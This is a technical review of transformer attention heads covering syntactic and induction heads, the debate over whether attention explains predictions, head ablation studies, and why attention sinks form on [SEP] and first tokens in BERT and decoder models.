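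*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) looked for heads by their effect instead of their attention pattern. It transferred the outputs of single heads between runs of a model that was translating, and measured which heads changed the grammatical structure of the translation. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, most of the effect came from a single head, while in mGPT it was spread more widely. These heads influence grammar but may not attend from a word to its grammatical partner, so calling them syntactic heads would use one name for two different findings.

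Grammatical attention also occurs in decoders, but the evidence consists of a few heads in a few models. No recent large decoder seems to have a published table of relations and baselines as complete as the one for BERT-base.

### Induction heads in models that fill in masks

The evidence for induction heads, by contrast, comes mostly from decoders. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 decoder models, and many other researchers have since found induction heads in such models. Researchers appear to have published little or no work on whether BERT has them.

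A masked-word model could use a similar mechanism. If the text contains "A B C" and later "A [mask] C", the model could find the earlier passage and copy "B". But the decoder circuit would not work unchanged, because it starts by matching the current token, and the masked position has no token to match. The model would first have to bring in information from the mask's neighbours.

*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found exactly this in small masked diffusion models, which attend in both directions and learn to fill in masked tokens. Heads in the first layer record each position's left and right neighbours. Heads in the second layer use this information to find the matching passage, attend to the missing token and copy it to the mask. The circuit matches best when two tokens on each side are the same, which gives it an effective window of five tokens. However, all six models had only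 two or three layers, and none of them was BERT.

*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reports similar heads in protein language models, which treat a protein as a sequence of amino acids. The researchers masked a position in one of two similar stretches of a protein. Some heads attended to the matching position in the other stretch and made the model more likely to predict that position's amino acid.

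These results make induction in BERT plausible. BERT-base has heads that attend to the previous token and heads that attend to the next one, the same two kinds that the small diffusion models use in their first layer. Nobody appears to have shown whether later heads in BERT combine them. BERT-era researchers could easily have missed heads that do this, because they tested grammar within sentences and did not use repeated sequences.

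### How common each type is

In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into twelve operations according to where it landed. He ran the model on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens each, taken from four novels. He excluded attention sinks, which received 60% of all attention, so the shares below are of the remaining 40%.

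| Where the attention goes | Share |
|---|---|
| The current token | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| Tokens 2 to 64 back | 37.2% |
| Content words at least 65 tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation at least 65 tokens back | 17.3% |
| Induction targets | 3.4% |
| Earlier copies of the current token, and the tokens before them | 2.5% |
| Quotation marks, sentence starts, numbers and similar | 5.8% |

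The previous token was the largest category for 214 heads, about a fifth of the total. Oskin also used the weights to trace which early heads supply information to the keys of 248 later heads. For 167 of these later heads, the early head that contributed most was in the first two layers, and these early heads put 49% of their attention on the previous token. This seven-billion-parameter model therefore has the kind of connection that Elhage and colleagues found in a two-layer model.

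Induction takes up little of the model's attention on ordinary prose, but a few heads strongly favor the tokens that induction would pick out. One head in layer 18 gives a token about 21 times the usual attention for its distance if it follows an earlier copy of the current token, and 176 times if the last two tokens both match. Novels contain few exact repeats, whereas a repeated random sequence gives induction heads a match at every step of the second copy. This helps to explain why *Copy-Paste Language Models*, which uses sequences of 128 random tokens, counts 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. A model with a separate copying component built in had only four, so the number of induction heads depends partly on the design.

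The boundaries of the type have also become less clear. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy whole words by meaning and also translate single words. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with heads that carry a representation of the model's task. In seven of twelve decoders, the strongest heads of the two types did not overlap, but heads that scored high on one measure also tended to score fairly high on the other.

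Oskin's figures suggest that specialised heads are less specialised than their names imply. In the median head, the largest category took only 23% of the attention that did not go to sinks. Heads looked nearly pure only when he merged the current token, the previous token and other nearby tokens into one group. BERT-era tests can hide such mixtures because they usually count only the word that gets the most attention, even if most of the attention goes elsewhere. Oskin's figures do not overturn the earlier findings. In the translation models of Voita and colleagues, positional heads gave more than 80% of their attention, on average, to a single token, and those models were much smaller than Mistral-7B.

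The census has no category for grammar. Oskin's method counts a verb's attention to its subject five words earlier as attention to a nearby token. Some of the 37.2% in that group may therefore follow grammatical relations, and measuring how much would require labelled sentences like those Clark and colleagues used.

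## Whether an attention pattern shows what a head does

Positional, syntactic and rare-word heads are named for the tokens they attend to. Such a name is useful only if the attention pattern tells us something about the head's effect on the model's output. Academic NLP researchers argued about whether it does in 2019, and in 2021 Elhage and colleagues worked out how heads can make one another's patterns misleading. Attention patterns alone can't answer the question, so the most useful evidence comes from experiments that remove heads or interfere with what they learn.

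### The debate over attention as explanation

The debate began with models simpler than transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the model bases its answer on that average. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map and treated the highlighted words as the reason for the answer. Jain and Wallace argued that, if this were right, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different answers.

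Jain and Wallace first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which shows how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word, and the change in the output when they removed the word. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the words in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. With a recurrent network, attention and gradients had an average correlation of only 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on posts about hockey and baseball. Both figures rose to about 0.65 with a simpler network that processes each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into every vector, so a large weight on the vector for "waste" need not mean that the word itself was important.

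Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights suggested that "waste" was responsible for the prediction. They found very different weights that pointed to "was" instead and gave the same prediction. They could do this for many texts. For medical records of patients with diabetes, however, changing the attention often changed the prediction, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis.

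Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected that Jain and Wallace's second experiment had searched for new attention weights separately for each text, without showing that any one model would produce them. They therefore trained a second model to imitate the first model's predictions while attending to different words. The second model could do this, but on most datasets its attention could not differ as much as the earlier experiment had suggested without affecting the predictions.

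"Attention is not not Explanation" also tested whether the models needed attention. Giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball posts. Since attention made so little difference, altering it on these datasets is a weak test of whether it can explain predictions.

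In their last test, they gave fixed attention weights to a simple model that sees each word without its context. The table shows its F1 scores on two of the four datasets.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every word | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
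| Taken from the model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The recurrent model's attention weights evidently pick out informative words, but the test does not show that the model itself relied on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what people want from an explanation. Attention may offer a plausible account of a prediction, but their results are a reason to doubt that it gives the one faithful account.

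*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) replied that researchers who want to know which input words mattered should use saliency methods, which were designed for that. These methods have problems too. Elhage and colleagues give the example of an induction head that attends almost entirely to one token. This saturates the softmax, so a small change in the attention scores barely changes the weights. A gradient-based method would give little credit to the token before the target, although the head needs that token to find the target. The 2023 survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon.

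The 2019 experiments tested which words were responsible for a prediction in models with one attention layer, so they do not directly show what a transformer head does. But the cause that Jain and Wallace suspected also exists in transformers. After the first layer, the vector at "river" can contain information from other words, and a later head that attends to "river" may be collecting that information.

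### How heads affect one another's patterns

Elhage and colleagues described this problem exactly for models that have attention layers but no feed-forward layers. A head that acts alone is easy to interpret. An earlier head can complicate this by changing the later head's queries, keys or values:

- In query composition, the earlier head adds information at the current token, which changes what the later head looks for.
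- In key composition, which induction heads depend on, it adds information at the tokens that the later head might attend to.
- In value composition, it changes the information that the later head picks up from a token.

With query and key composition, the later head's pattern shows where it attends, but not why. With value composition, the pattern can mislead about where the information came from. Suppose in "The river froze in", an early head gives 0.9 of the attention from "froze" to "river", and a later head gives 0.8 of the attention from "in" to "froze". Together they carry information from "river" to "in" with a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, although neither head attends from "in" to "river". In general, if A₁ and A₂ are the earlier and later heads' attention patterns, the combined pattern is A₂A₁. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head.

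"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" measured how much value composition mattered in a two-layer model by running the model several times on the same text. The first run recorded all the attention patterns, which were kept fixed in later runs. The second run saved each head's output but added nothing to the residual stream, so the model had to predict from the current token alone. The third run added the outputs saved from the second, so each head could affect the prediction directly but not through another head. A further run allowed chains of two heads. The drop in the model's error from one run to the next measures how much each kind of path contributes.

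Chains of two heads made only a small difference. Elhage and colleagues expected them to matter more in larger models, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers. Their measurement keeps the attention patterns fixed, so it does not capture query and key composition. In models with feed-forward layers, those layers can also change the information that a later head receives.

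### Different patterns for the same task

Even a head's own pattern may be less informative than it looks, because a model can learn to solve the same problem in several ways. Wen and colleagues studied this with sequences of correctly nested brackets such as "[ ]". To predict a closing bracket, a model has to know the most recent unclosed bracket. An obvious solution is a head that attends to exactly that bracket, and earlier researchers had reported such patterns.

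Wen and colleagues worked out which other patterns would do. They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Let u be what a bracket contributes to the second head's output, which is its attention weight multiplied by its value vector, before any rescaling. For a model to predict perfectly on sequences of any length, every matching pair has to satisfy

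u(opening) + u(closing) = 0

The proof inserts the same matching pair of brackets into a sequence many times. The extra pairs are already closed, so they should not affect what comes next. If their contributions did not cancel out, enough copies would outweigh everything else, and the model's output could no longer reflect which earlier bracket was still open.

A head can meet this condition while giving every bracket equal attention. The closed pairs cancel out, leaving the open brackets, and the feed-forward layer can identify the innermost one. The attention pattern of such a model doesn't show how the brackets are nested. Models that Wen and colleagues trained with attention fixed in this way reached over 99% accuracy.

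Ordinary training also produced a wide range of patterns. The researchers trained small models from 40 random starting points and compared their second-layer attention on a test sequence. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, yet the average squared difference in attention between two models was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 for completely random patterns. But when they fixed the first layer so that it supplied only type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24 in the version they measured.

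Not all of these models found a perfect solution. Their accuracy was lower on sequences about 16 times longer than those in training, and it tended to be higher for models whose pairs cancelled out better. So the experiment shows that similar accuracy on familiar sequences does not imply similar attention. The equal-attention model supports a stronger claim, that even a perfect solution may have an uninformative pattern.

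An attention pattern is therefore weak evidence that a head implements a particular algorithm. The absence of a pattern is weak evidence too, since a decoder without clear syntactic heads might still handle grammar well. None of this casts doubt on the existence of BERT's syntactic heads, which beat fixed-distance baselines and a randomly weighted model.

### Removing heads from trained models

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from trained models without retraining them. They first removed encoder heads one at a time from an English-to-French translation model with 16 heads per layer. The translation score changed significantly for only 8 of the 96 encoder heads, and in half of those cases it improved. They then removed heads in groups, starting with the least important by a gradient-based estimate. The translation model could lose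 about 20% of its heads, and a version of BERT about 40%, before performance noticeably dropped.

A head can therefore have a clear pattern without being necessary. But ablation can miss a head's importance when other parts of the model compensate, as Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers found three heads that attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. When they disabled all three, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only about 5%. Backup heads, which had contributed little before, now copied the name.

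Some heads that seemed unnecessary in the translation model may have had backups too, but Michel and colleagues did not test for this. In a 2023 note on the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Olah also pointed out that Wang and colleagues had analyzed their circuit only on a narrow range of inputs.

Olsson and colleagues ablated heads and observed models during training to test whether induction heads are responsible for in-context learning, which they defined as better prediction later in a text than earlier. They measured it by comparing a model's error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, induction heads appeared during a short period early in training, and in-context learning improved sharply at the same time. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, showed no such improvement.

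To test whether the formation of induction heads was connected to the jump in in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues altered the attention mechanism so that each token's key could include some of the previous token's key. This supplies information that would otherwise have to come from a previous-token head, so even a one-layer model can perform induction. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than they had without the change.

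In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads after training greatly reduced in-context learning. Together with the result from altering the keys, this is strong causal evidence. Olsson and colleagues did not run the same ablations on their large models, where the main evidence is that induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time. Something else that develops then might cause much of the improvement.

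More recent ablations suggest that this caution was justified. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* also removed heads from twelve decoders and tested whether the models could still pick up a task from a few examples. Performance depended mostly on the heads that represent the task, especially in the larger models, and less on induction heads. Many of the task heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. The two papers measure different abilities. A model can predict the 500th token of a novel better than the 50th without having learned a new task, so induction heads could be important for that kind of prediction and matter less for learning a task from examples.

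### Suppressing BERT's syntactic attention during training

Another weakness of removing heads after training is that it may do damage even when a head has lost its purpose, because other parts of the network may have adapted to the head's output. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) compares some learned structures to the human tailbone for this reason. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that syntactic attention matters. Across 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, those whose attention followed grammar more closely were no better at filling in masked words or judging grammar.

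Chen and colleagues therefore studied how this attention develops, much as Olsson and colleagues had done for induction heads. They trained BERT-base three times and regularly applied a version of Clark and colleagues' test, choosing the best head for each grammatical relation. The score rose abruptly at about the same point in each run, during a steep fall in the model's error between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Soon afterwards, the models improved sharply on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" to "These patients do respect himself".

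The order of events suggests that syntactic attention helps BERT to learn grammar, but does not prove it. To test this, the researchers added a term to the training objective:

L = L_masked words + λ Σ γ(x, y)

The sum covers all pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words in any head, added over both directions. A positive λ penalises attention between linked words, and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs. GLUE is a collection of language understanding tasks. On BLiMP, guessing would score about 50%.

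| Training | Error on masked words | GLUE score | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 74% |
| Syntactic attention rewarded | 2.39 | 0.59 | 74% |
| Syntactic attention penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 75% |

Models trained with the penalty throughout never showed the sudden improvement in grammar. After 300,000 steps, they scored 62% on BLiMP, compared with 75% for models trained normally. Rewarding syntactic attention, however, left the grammar score about the same and made the models much worse at predicting masked words.

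The brief penalty produced a slightly better model at 100,000 steps, but the advantage was gone by 300,000. When the researchers lifted the penalty later, syntactic attention no longer rose sharply. The penalised models had by then begun to improve in another way, apparently by using words from further away. Chen and colleagues concluded that syntactic attention competes with other useful strategies early in training.

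The penalty on syntactic attention also discourages attention to neighbours, because many grammatically linked words stand next to each other. The penalised models did attend less to nearby words. Their grammar may therefore have suffered because information could no longer pass easily between neighbouring words, rather than because they lacked heads for particular relations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could be something closely associated with syntactic attention rather than syntactic attention itself.

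Even so, BERT-era analysis now has evidence it lacked in 2019. The test devised by Clark and colleagues seems to detect something BERT needs when it learns grammar, or something closely tied to it. This is compatible with the results of Michel and colleagues, because a finished model may not need a particular head even if it needed that kind of attention during training. Training on ordinary text also appears to constrain attention patterns more than the bracket task does, since syntactic attention rose in all three runs and in five other BERT models with published snapshots. The score for syntactic attention is an overall average, however, so individual heads could still differ between runs.

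The evidence for BERT's syntactic attention now resembles the evidence for induction heads, because Chen and colleagues drew on the work of Olsson and colleagues. In both cases, an attention pattern forms suddenly, an ability improves at the same time or soon after, and interfering with training affects both the pattern and the ability. Induction heads are still better explained, since researchers can trace the steps from the earlier token to the prediction in small models. Chen and colleagues show that suppressing syntactic attention harms BERT's grammar, but they do not trace how later layers use the information it provides.

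## Whether attention to [SEP] and attention to the first token do the same job

When Clark and colleagues tested BERT's heads for grammar, they ignored attention to [CLS] and [SEP], the special tokens that mark the start of an input and the end of each segment. These tokens receive a large share of BERT's attention, as the first token does in GPT-type models. Researchers in both communities suggested that heads attend to these tokens when they have nothing useful to do, which would make the attention a no-op, an operation that changes almost nothing. But a token might also receive a lot of attention because it stores information that many heads use, and the attention map would look much the same.

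### Attention to [SEP] in BERT

Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, each made of two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens long. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP]. Most passages were close to the maximum length and each contained two [SEP] tokens, so evenly spread attention would have given [SEP] only about 1/64 of the total, or 1.6%. Heads in early layers tended to favour [CLS], and heads in the last layers favoured full stops and commas. A separately trained version of BERT that ignores capital letters showed a similar pattern, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

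Clark and colleagues found evidence against the idea that [SEP] gathers a summary of its segment for other heads to read. If it did, [SEP] should attend broadly to the words of the segment, but more than 90% of its attention went to itself and the other [SEP]. The remaining attention could still bring in some information over several layers.

Clark and colleagues speculated that a head attends to [SEP] when its function does not apply. They based this on heads with a known function. For example, in head 10 of layer 8, which links direct objects to their verbs, words that are not nouns attend mostly to [SEP].

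*What Does BERT Look At?* measured how sensitive BERT's error on masked words was to each attention weight. The gradients for attention to [SEP] became very small starting in layer 5, where that attention also became high. Slightly more or less attention to [SEP] would therefore barely change BERT's predictions. This fits the no-op explanation and is hard to reconcile with the idea that [SEP] holds an important summary, because attending more or less to such a summary should change the predictions.

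However, the gradient measures the effect of changing one attention weight while the others stay fixed. When BERT runs, each head's weights must add up to one, so any attention that leaves [SEP] must go to other tokens. The test suggests that what the heads read from [SEP] has little effect on BERT's output, but it does not show how BERT would behave if the heads could not attend to [SEP].

### Attention to the first token in GPT-2

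*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) found a similar concentration in GPT-2 Small, which has the same number of layers and heads as BERT-base. On Wikipedia sentences, an average of 57% of attention went to the first token, and some heads gave it more than 97%.

These figures need a different baseline from BERT's because GPT-2's tokens can't attend to later ones. The second token can attend to only two tokens, the third to three, and so on. Sentences in this dataset average about 28 tokens. If every token in a sentence of that length divided its attention equally among the tokens available to it, the first token would receive 14% of the total. It actually receives about four times that share.

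Vig and Belinkov called this "null attention". They thought tokens attend to the first token by default when nothing elsewhere is relevant, and they excluded this attention from the rest of their analysis. They noted that this explanation fits evidence that models can lose many heads without much harm, but they did not test it.

NLP researchers had described the pattern in both an encoder and a decoder by 2019, two years before transformer circuits research began. Circuits researchers therefore weren't simply finding in GPT what others had found only in BERT.

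Later measurements gave similar figures for other decoders. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the first token received 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium on web text. Oskin reported 60% for all sinks in Mistral-7B.

The two patterns match only partly in location. BERT also has a first token, [CLS], but its middle layers attend more to [SEP]. But heavy attention to [SEP] in BERT and to the first token in GPT-2 is largely absent from the earliest layers. Some decoders also attend heavily to full stops, as BERT's last layers do.

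### How much these tokens contribute

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that an attention weight is only half of what determines a token's contribution. The output of a head at position i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention from token i to token j, and f(xⱼ) is the vector that the head takes from token j after applying its value and output matrices. The size of each contribution is the weight multiplied by the length of this vector. Suppose a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.9 and a noun a weight of 0.1. If the vector from [SEP] has length 0.1 and the vector from the noun has length 2, the contributions are

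- [SEP]: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- noun: 0.1 × 2 = 0.2

The noun contributes more than twice as much as [SEP], although it gets only a ninth as much attention.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT-base, using the passages that Clark and colleagues had released. The special tokens and punctuation again received high attention weights, but their contributions were generally small. For [SEP], the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so its vectors tended to be shortest where it received the most attention. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

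This supports the no-op explanation, but it is not entirely new evidence. The gradient that Clark and colleagues measured for a single attention weight is

∂L/∂αᵢⱼ = gᵢ · f(xⱼ)

where L is the model's error and gᵢ shows how the error responds to a change in the head's output. If f(xⱼ) is very short, the gradient will usually be small as well. Kobayashi and colleagues made the same connection in words, suggesting that short vectors could account for the earlier result. The two studies agree partly because they measured related quantities.

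Tokens that don't attract much attention can also have short vectors. Across BERT's vocabulary, Kobayashi and colleagues found that common words tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.69 even after they excluded special tokens and punctuation. BERT seems to reduce the contribution of common, uninformative words, and [SEP] appears in every input. This could explain why [SEP]'s vectors are short on average, but not why they are even shorter where [SEP] gets more attention.

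In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), Guo, Pai and colleagues measured the same kind of vector in decoders, again after the output matrix. They gave Llama 3.1-8B the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." with a start marker in front. In many heads, much of the attention went to the start marker, but the vectors that heads took from it were much shorter on average than those from other tokens. Guo and colleagues credit an earlier 2024 paper with discovering that sinks have small value vectors.

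The findings on encoders and decoders match most closely on vector size. Two teams measured essentially the same quantity in models with different training objectives and restrictions on attention, and both found that heavily attended tokens had short vectors and contributed little. Kobayashi and colleagues also found short vectors in a German-to-English translation model they trained, where the decoder paid a lot of attention to the marker at the end of the source sentence but that marker's vectors were short.

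### What happens without the first tokens

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that models can depend on the first tokens even if attention to the first token is a no-op. They wanted decoders to process very long texts. A decoder normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes up more and more memory as the text grows. A sliding window saves memory by keeping only the most recent tokens. But the models' predictions deteriorated sharply as soon as the window no longer included the first tokens.

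In one test on a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 instead lowered it to 5.40. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

The meaning of a book's first four words seems unlikely to matter much to its later chapters, so Xiao and colleagues tested whether the model relied on it. They replaced the words with four line breaks, and the perplexity was 5.60. Evidently the model relied on having tokens in the first positions, whatever they were. They named these tokens attention sinks.

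The size of the effect varied widely between models. The table shows the perplexity on a longer collection of books for different numbers of first tokens kept in memory. The total number of tokens in memory was the same for a given model.

| Model | No first tokens | One | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
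| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |

Xiao and colleagues traced the failure to the softmax. The weight of token j is

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

where s₁ to sₙ are the raw attention scores. If the first token has a much higher score than the others, it supplies most of the denominator. Without it, the denominator shrinks and every other weight grows. In the earlier example, suppose that the token with a weight of 0.9 is a sink and disappears. The noun's weight then rises from 0.1 to 1, and its contribution rises from 0.2 to 2. A head that was nearly silent now adds ten times as much of a word it had no use for. When this happens in many heads at once, it can easily ruin the prediction.

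The sliding-window experiment is consistent with the gradients in BERT. A sink can contribute almost nothing itself and still be essential, because it keeps attention away from tokens that would contribute a lot. The experiment therefore supports a version of the no-op explanation in which the head does little only while the sink is there.

These experiments don't show whether BERT would fail in the same way without [SEP]. In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues show BERT-base's attention maps for one sentence. [SEP] receives very high attention in most layers, which they take as evidence that sinks are common to transformers in general. The maps confirm a pattern that Clark and colleagues had already measured on 1,000 passages, but Xiao and colleagues did not remove [SEP] or examine its value vectors. A comparable test would block attention to [SEP], let the softmax redistribute it, and check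 how well BERT still predicts masked words. The special tokens might substitute for each other, so the test would have to block attention to [CLS] as well.

### Heads that are active only on some inputs

The no-op explanation also predicts that the same head will attend to a sink on some inputs and do useful work on others. Guo and colleagues found such a head in the middle of Llama-2-7B. It gave most of its attention to the sink on Wikipedia text but attended to other tokens on GitHub code. Setting the head's output to zero made the model considerably worse at predicting code but had little effect on Wikipedia text. Guo and colleagues call the head dormant on Wikipedia text and active on code.

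The direct-object head in BERT seems to work similarly, except that it switches from word to word within a sentence. Guo and colleagues reproduced this kind of switching in a one-layer transformer with a single head. They trained it on artificial text in which each character usually depended only on the one before it. But after "t", "e" or a space, the model had to repeat the character that preceded it, so "ht" had to be followed by another "h". The head learned to attend to the previous character in these cases and to the start marker in all others. Without the head, the model could no longer repeat characters correctly, but it predicted the rest of the text as well as before.

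The evidence for this switching is stronger in decoders. Clark and colleagues inferred it in BERT from attention maps, without testing whether BERT could do without the direct-object head's output on words that aren't direct objects. The Llama-2-7B example is also limited, because Guo and colleagues chose that head for being easy to interpret. They found that many other heads also depend on the kind of text, but what activates them may be less clear.

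### Whether sinks carry information

In a decoder, the first token's vector doesn't depend on the text that follows, so it can't store a summary of that text. If the first token is a start marker, a head that attends to it always receives the same vector, and only the amount the head adds can vary. The no-op explanation is therefore more secure for the first token than for [SEP], which can attend to the whole input in every layer. It is also less certain for full stops that act as sinks in decoders, since they can collect information from everything before them.

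A constant vector may still be useful. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 studies, lists several explanations besides the no-op. One is that sinks supply a bias, a fixed amount that the model adds regardless of the input. Another is that they act as anchors that keep the model's vectors stable. Both are compatible with small value vectors, but they imply that the model uses what it takes from the sink.

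Some recent evidence shows that large models depend on sinks, but not how. Su and colleagues describe research on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that divides each feed-forward layer into many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Removing three of its 6,144 experts severely damaged the model's performance. Experts of this kind are strongly active on sink tokens, and removing them also made the attention sinks collapse. The damage could come from losing the sinks, as in the sliding-window experiment, or from losing some other function of these experts.

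The clearest example of a heavily attended token that stores information comes from image models. Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. Xiao and colleagues report that Darcet and colleagues found in 2023 that certain background patches attract a lot of attention and hold information about the whole picture. Xiao and colleagues mention this as a difference from sinks in language models, but elsewhere in the paper they treat the two as analogous. Su and colleagues show a result from another vision transformer in which the heavily attended background patches had small value vectors, as the no-op explanation predicts. Similar attention maps may therefore reflect different functions even among image models.

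BERT also has a token that gathers information, [CLS]. Clark and colleagues found that in the last layer, [CLS] attends about as broadly as if it split its attention equally among 49 tokens. This makes sense because BERT's training task on pairs of segments relies on the final [CLS] vector. [SEP], by contrast, attends almost entirely to [SEP] tokens, which strengthens the case that it is not a summary. This difference is also a reason not to assume that all special tokens do the same job in every layer.

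Su and colleagues group [SEP] and [CLS] with the first token of decoders as examples of one phenomenon, the attention sink. However, they define a sink partly by how little it contributes relative to the attention it receives, so a token that attracted as much attention but supplied important information would not count. Establishing whether a particular token is a sink therefore requires measuring its contribution, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for BERT and Guo and colleagues did for Llama.

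## Why unneeded attention collects on a few tokens

Su and colleagues report attention sinks in encoders, decoders, image models and models that combine images with text. All of these use softmax attention, so sinks might be a general feature of trained transformers or a side effect of the softmax formula. Several groups have tested this by training models with a different formula. Their results suggest that sinks depend on the formula, but that heads in any transformer may need some way to produce almost no output.

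### Why softmax weights can't all be small

The softmax function compares a head's raw scores with one another, so it can't register that all of them are low. Suppose a head can attend to four tokens, none of which is relevant, and each has a score of −5. Since exp(−5) is about 0.0067, each token gets a weight of

0.0067 / (4 × 0.0067) = 0.25

Four scores of +5 would give the same weights. The head therefore adds the average of four irrelevant value vectors to the residual stream. Adding 1 to the denominator changes the result:

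0.0067 / (1 + 4 × 0.0067) ≈ 0.0066

The four weights now total about 0.026, and the head adds almost nothing. The 1 has the same effect as a fifth token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zeros. A sink has much the same effect in an ordinary transformer because it has a high score and a short value vector.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), Gu, Pang and colleagues tested this explanation by training small Llama-type decoders with different attention formulas. In some models, they replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. They counted a head as having a sink if, on average, more than 0.3 of its attention went to the first token.

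| Attention formula | Heads with a sink on the first token | Error on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, with weights divided by their sum | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, without this division | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Softmax with an extra learned key whose value vector is zero | 0.00% | 3.72 |

The two sigmoid models differ only in whether the weights must add up to one, and only the model with that constraint developed sinks. At a billion parameters, 45.11% of heads had a sink with softmax, compared with 2.46% with sigmoid without the constraint. The error was slightly higher for the sigmoid model, at 3.10 compared with 3.07 for softmax.

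The extra key in the last row does not belong to any token in the text. In that model, 73.34% of heads had a sink on the extra key instead of the first token. Gu and colleagues then gave the extra key a fixed, nonzero value vector. When they made this vector long enough, the sink returned to the first token. This is good evidence for the no-op explanation, because attention moved away from the extra key once attending to it had a substantial effect.

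*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink to solve a simple task in which the model should respond only to a trigger. ReLU attention, whose weights need not add up to one, can solve the same task without a sink.

The formula does not determine which token becomes the sink. When Gu and colleagues put the same token in the second or third position of every training text, the sink moved to that position. A sink also appeared in models without explicit information about position, and in models that apply layer normalisation after each addition, as BERT does.

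### Protection against excessive mixing

The softmax constraint doesn't explain why so many heads in large models add so little. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that inactive heads prevent the model from mixing information too much. Attention averages vectors from different tokens, and after many layers these vectors can become too similar to be useful.

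To describe the mixing, they derived a limit on how much a small change to token i can affect the final vector of token j:

sensitivity of j to i ≤ Cᴸ Σ (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_L)

L is the number of layers and C is a constant that depends on the model. The sum covers every route information can take from i to j, and each α is the total attention that the heads give to one step of the route. A route with three steps, each with a weight of 0.5, contributes 0.125 to the sum. If a sink takes most of the attention and leaves 0.1 for each step, the contribution falls to 0.001. The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out how changing a token changes the weights.

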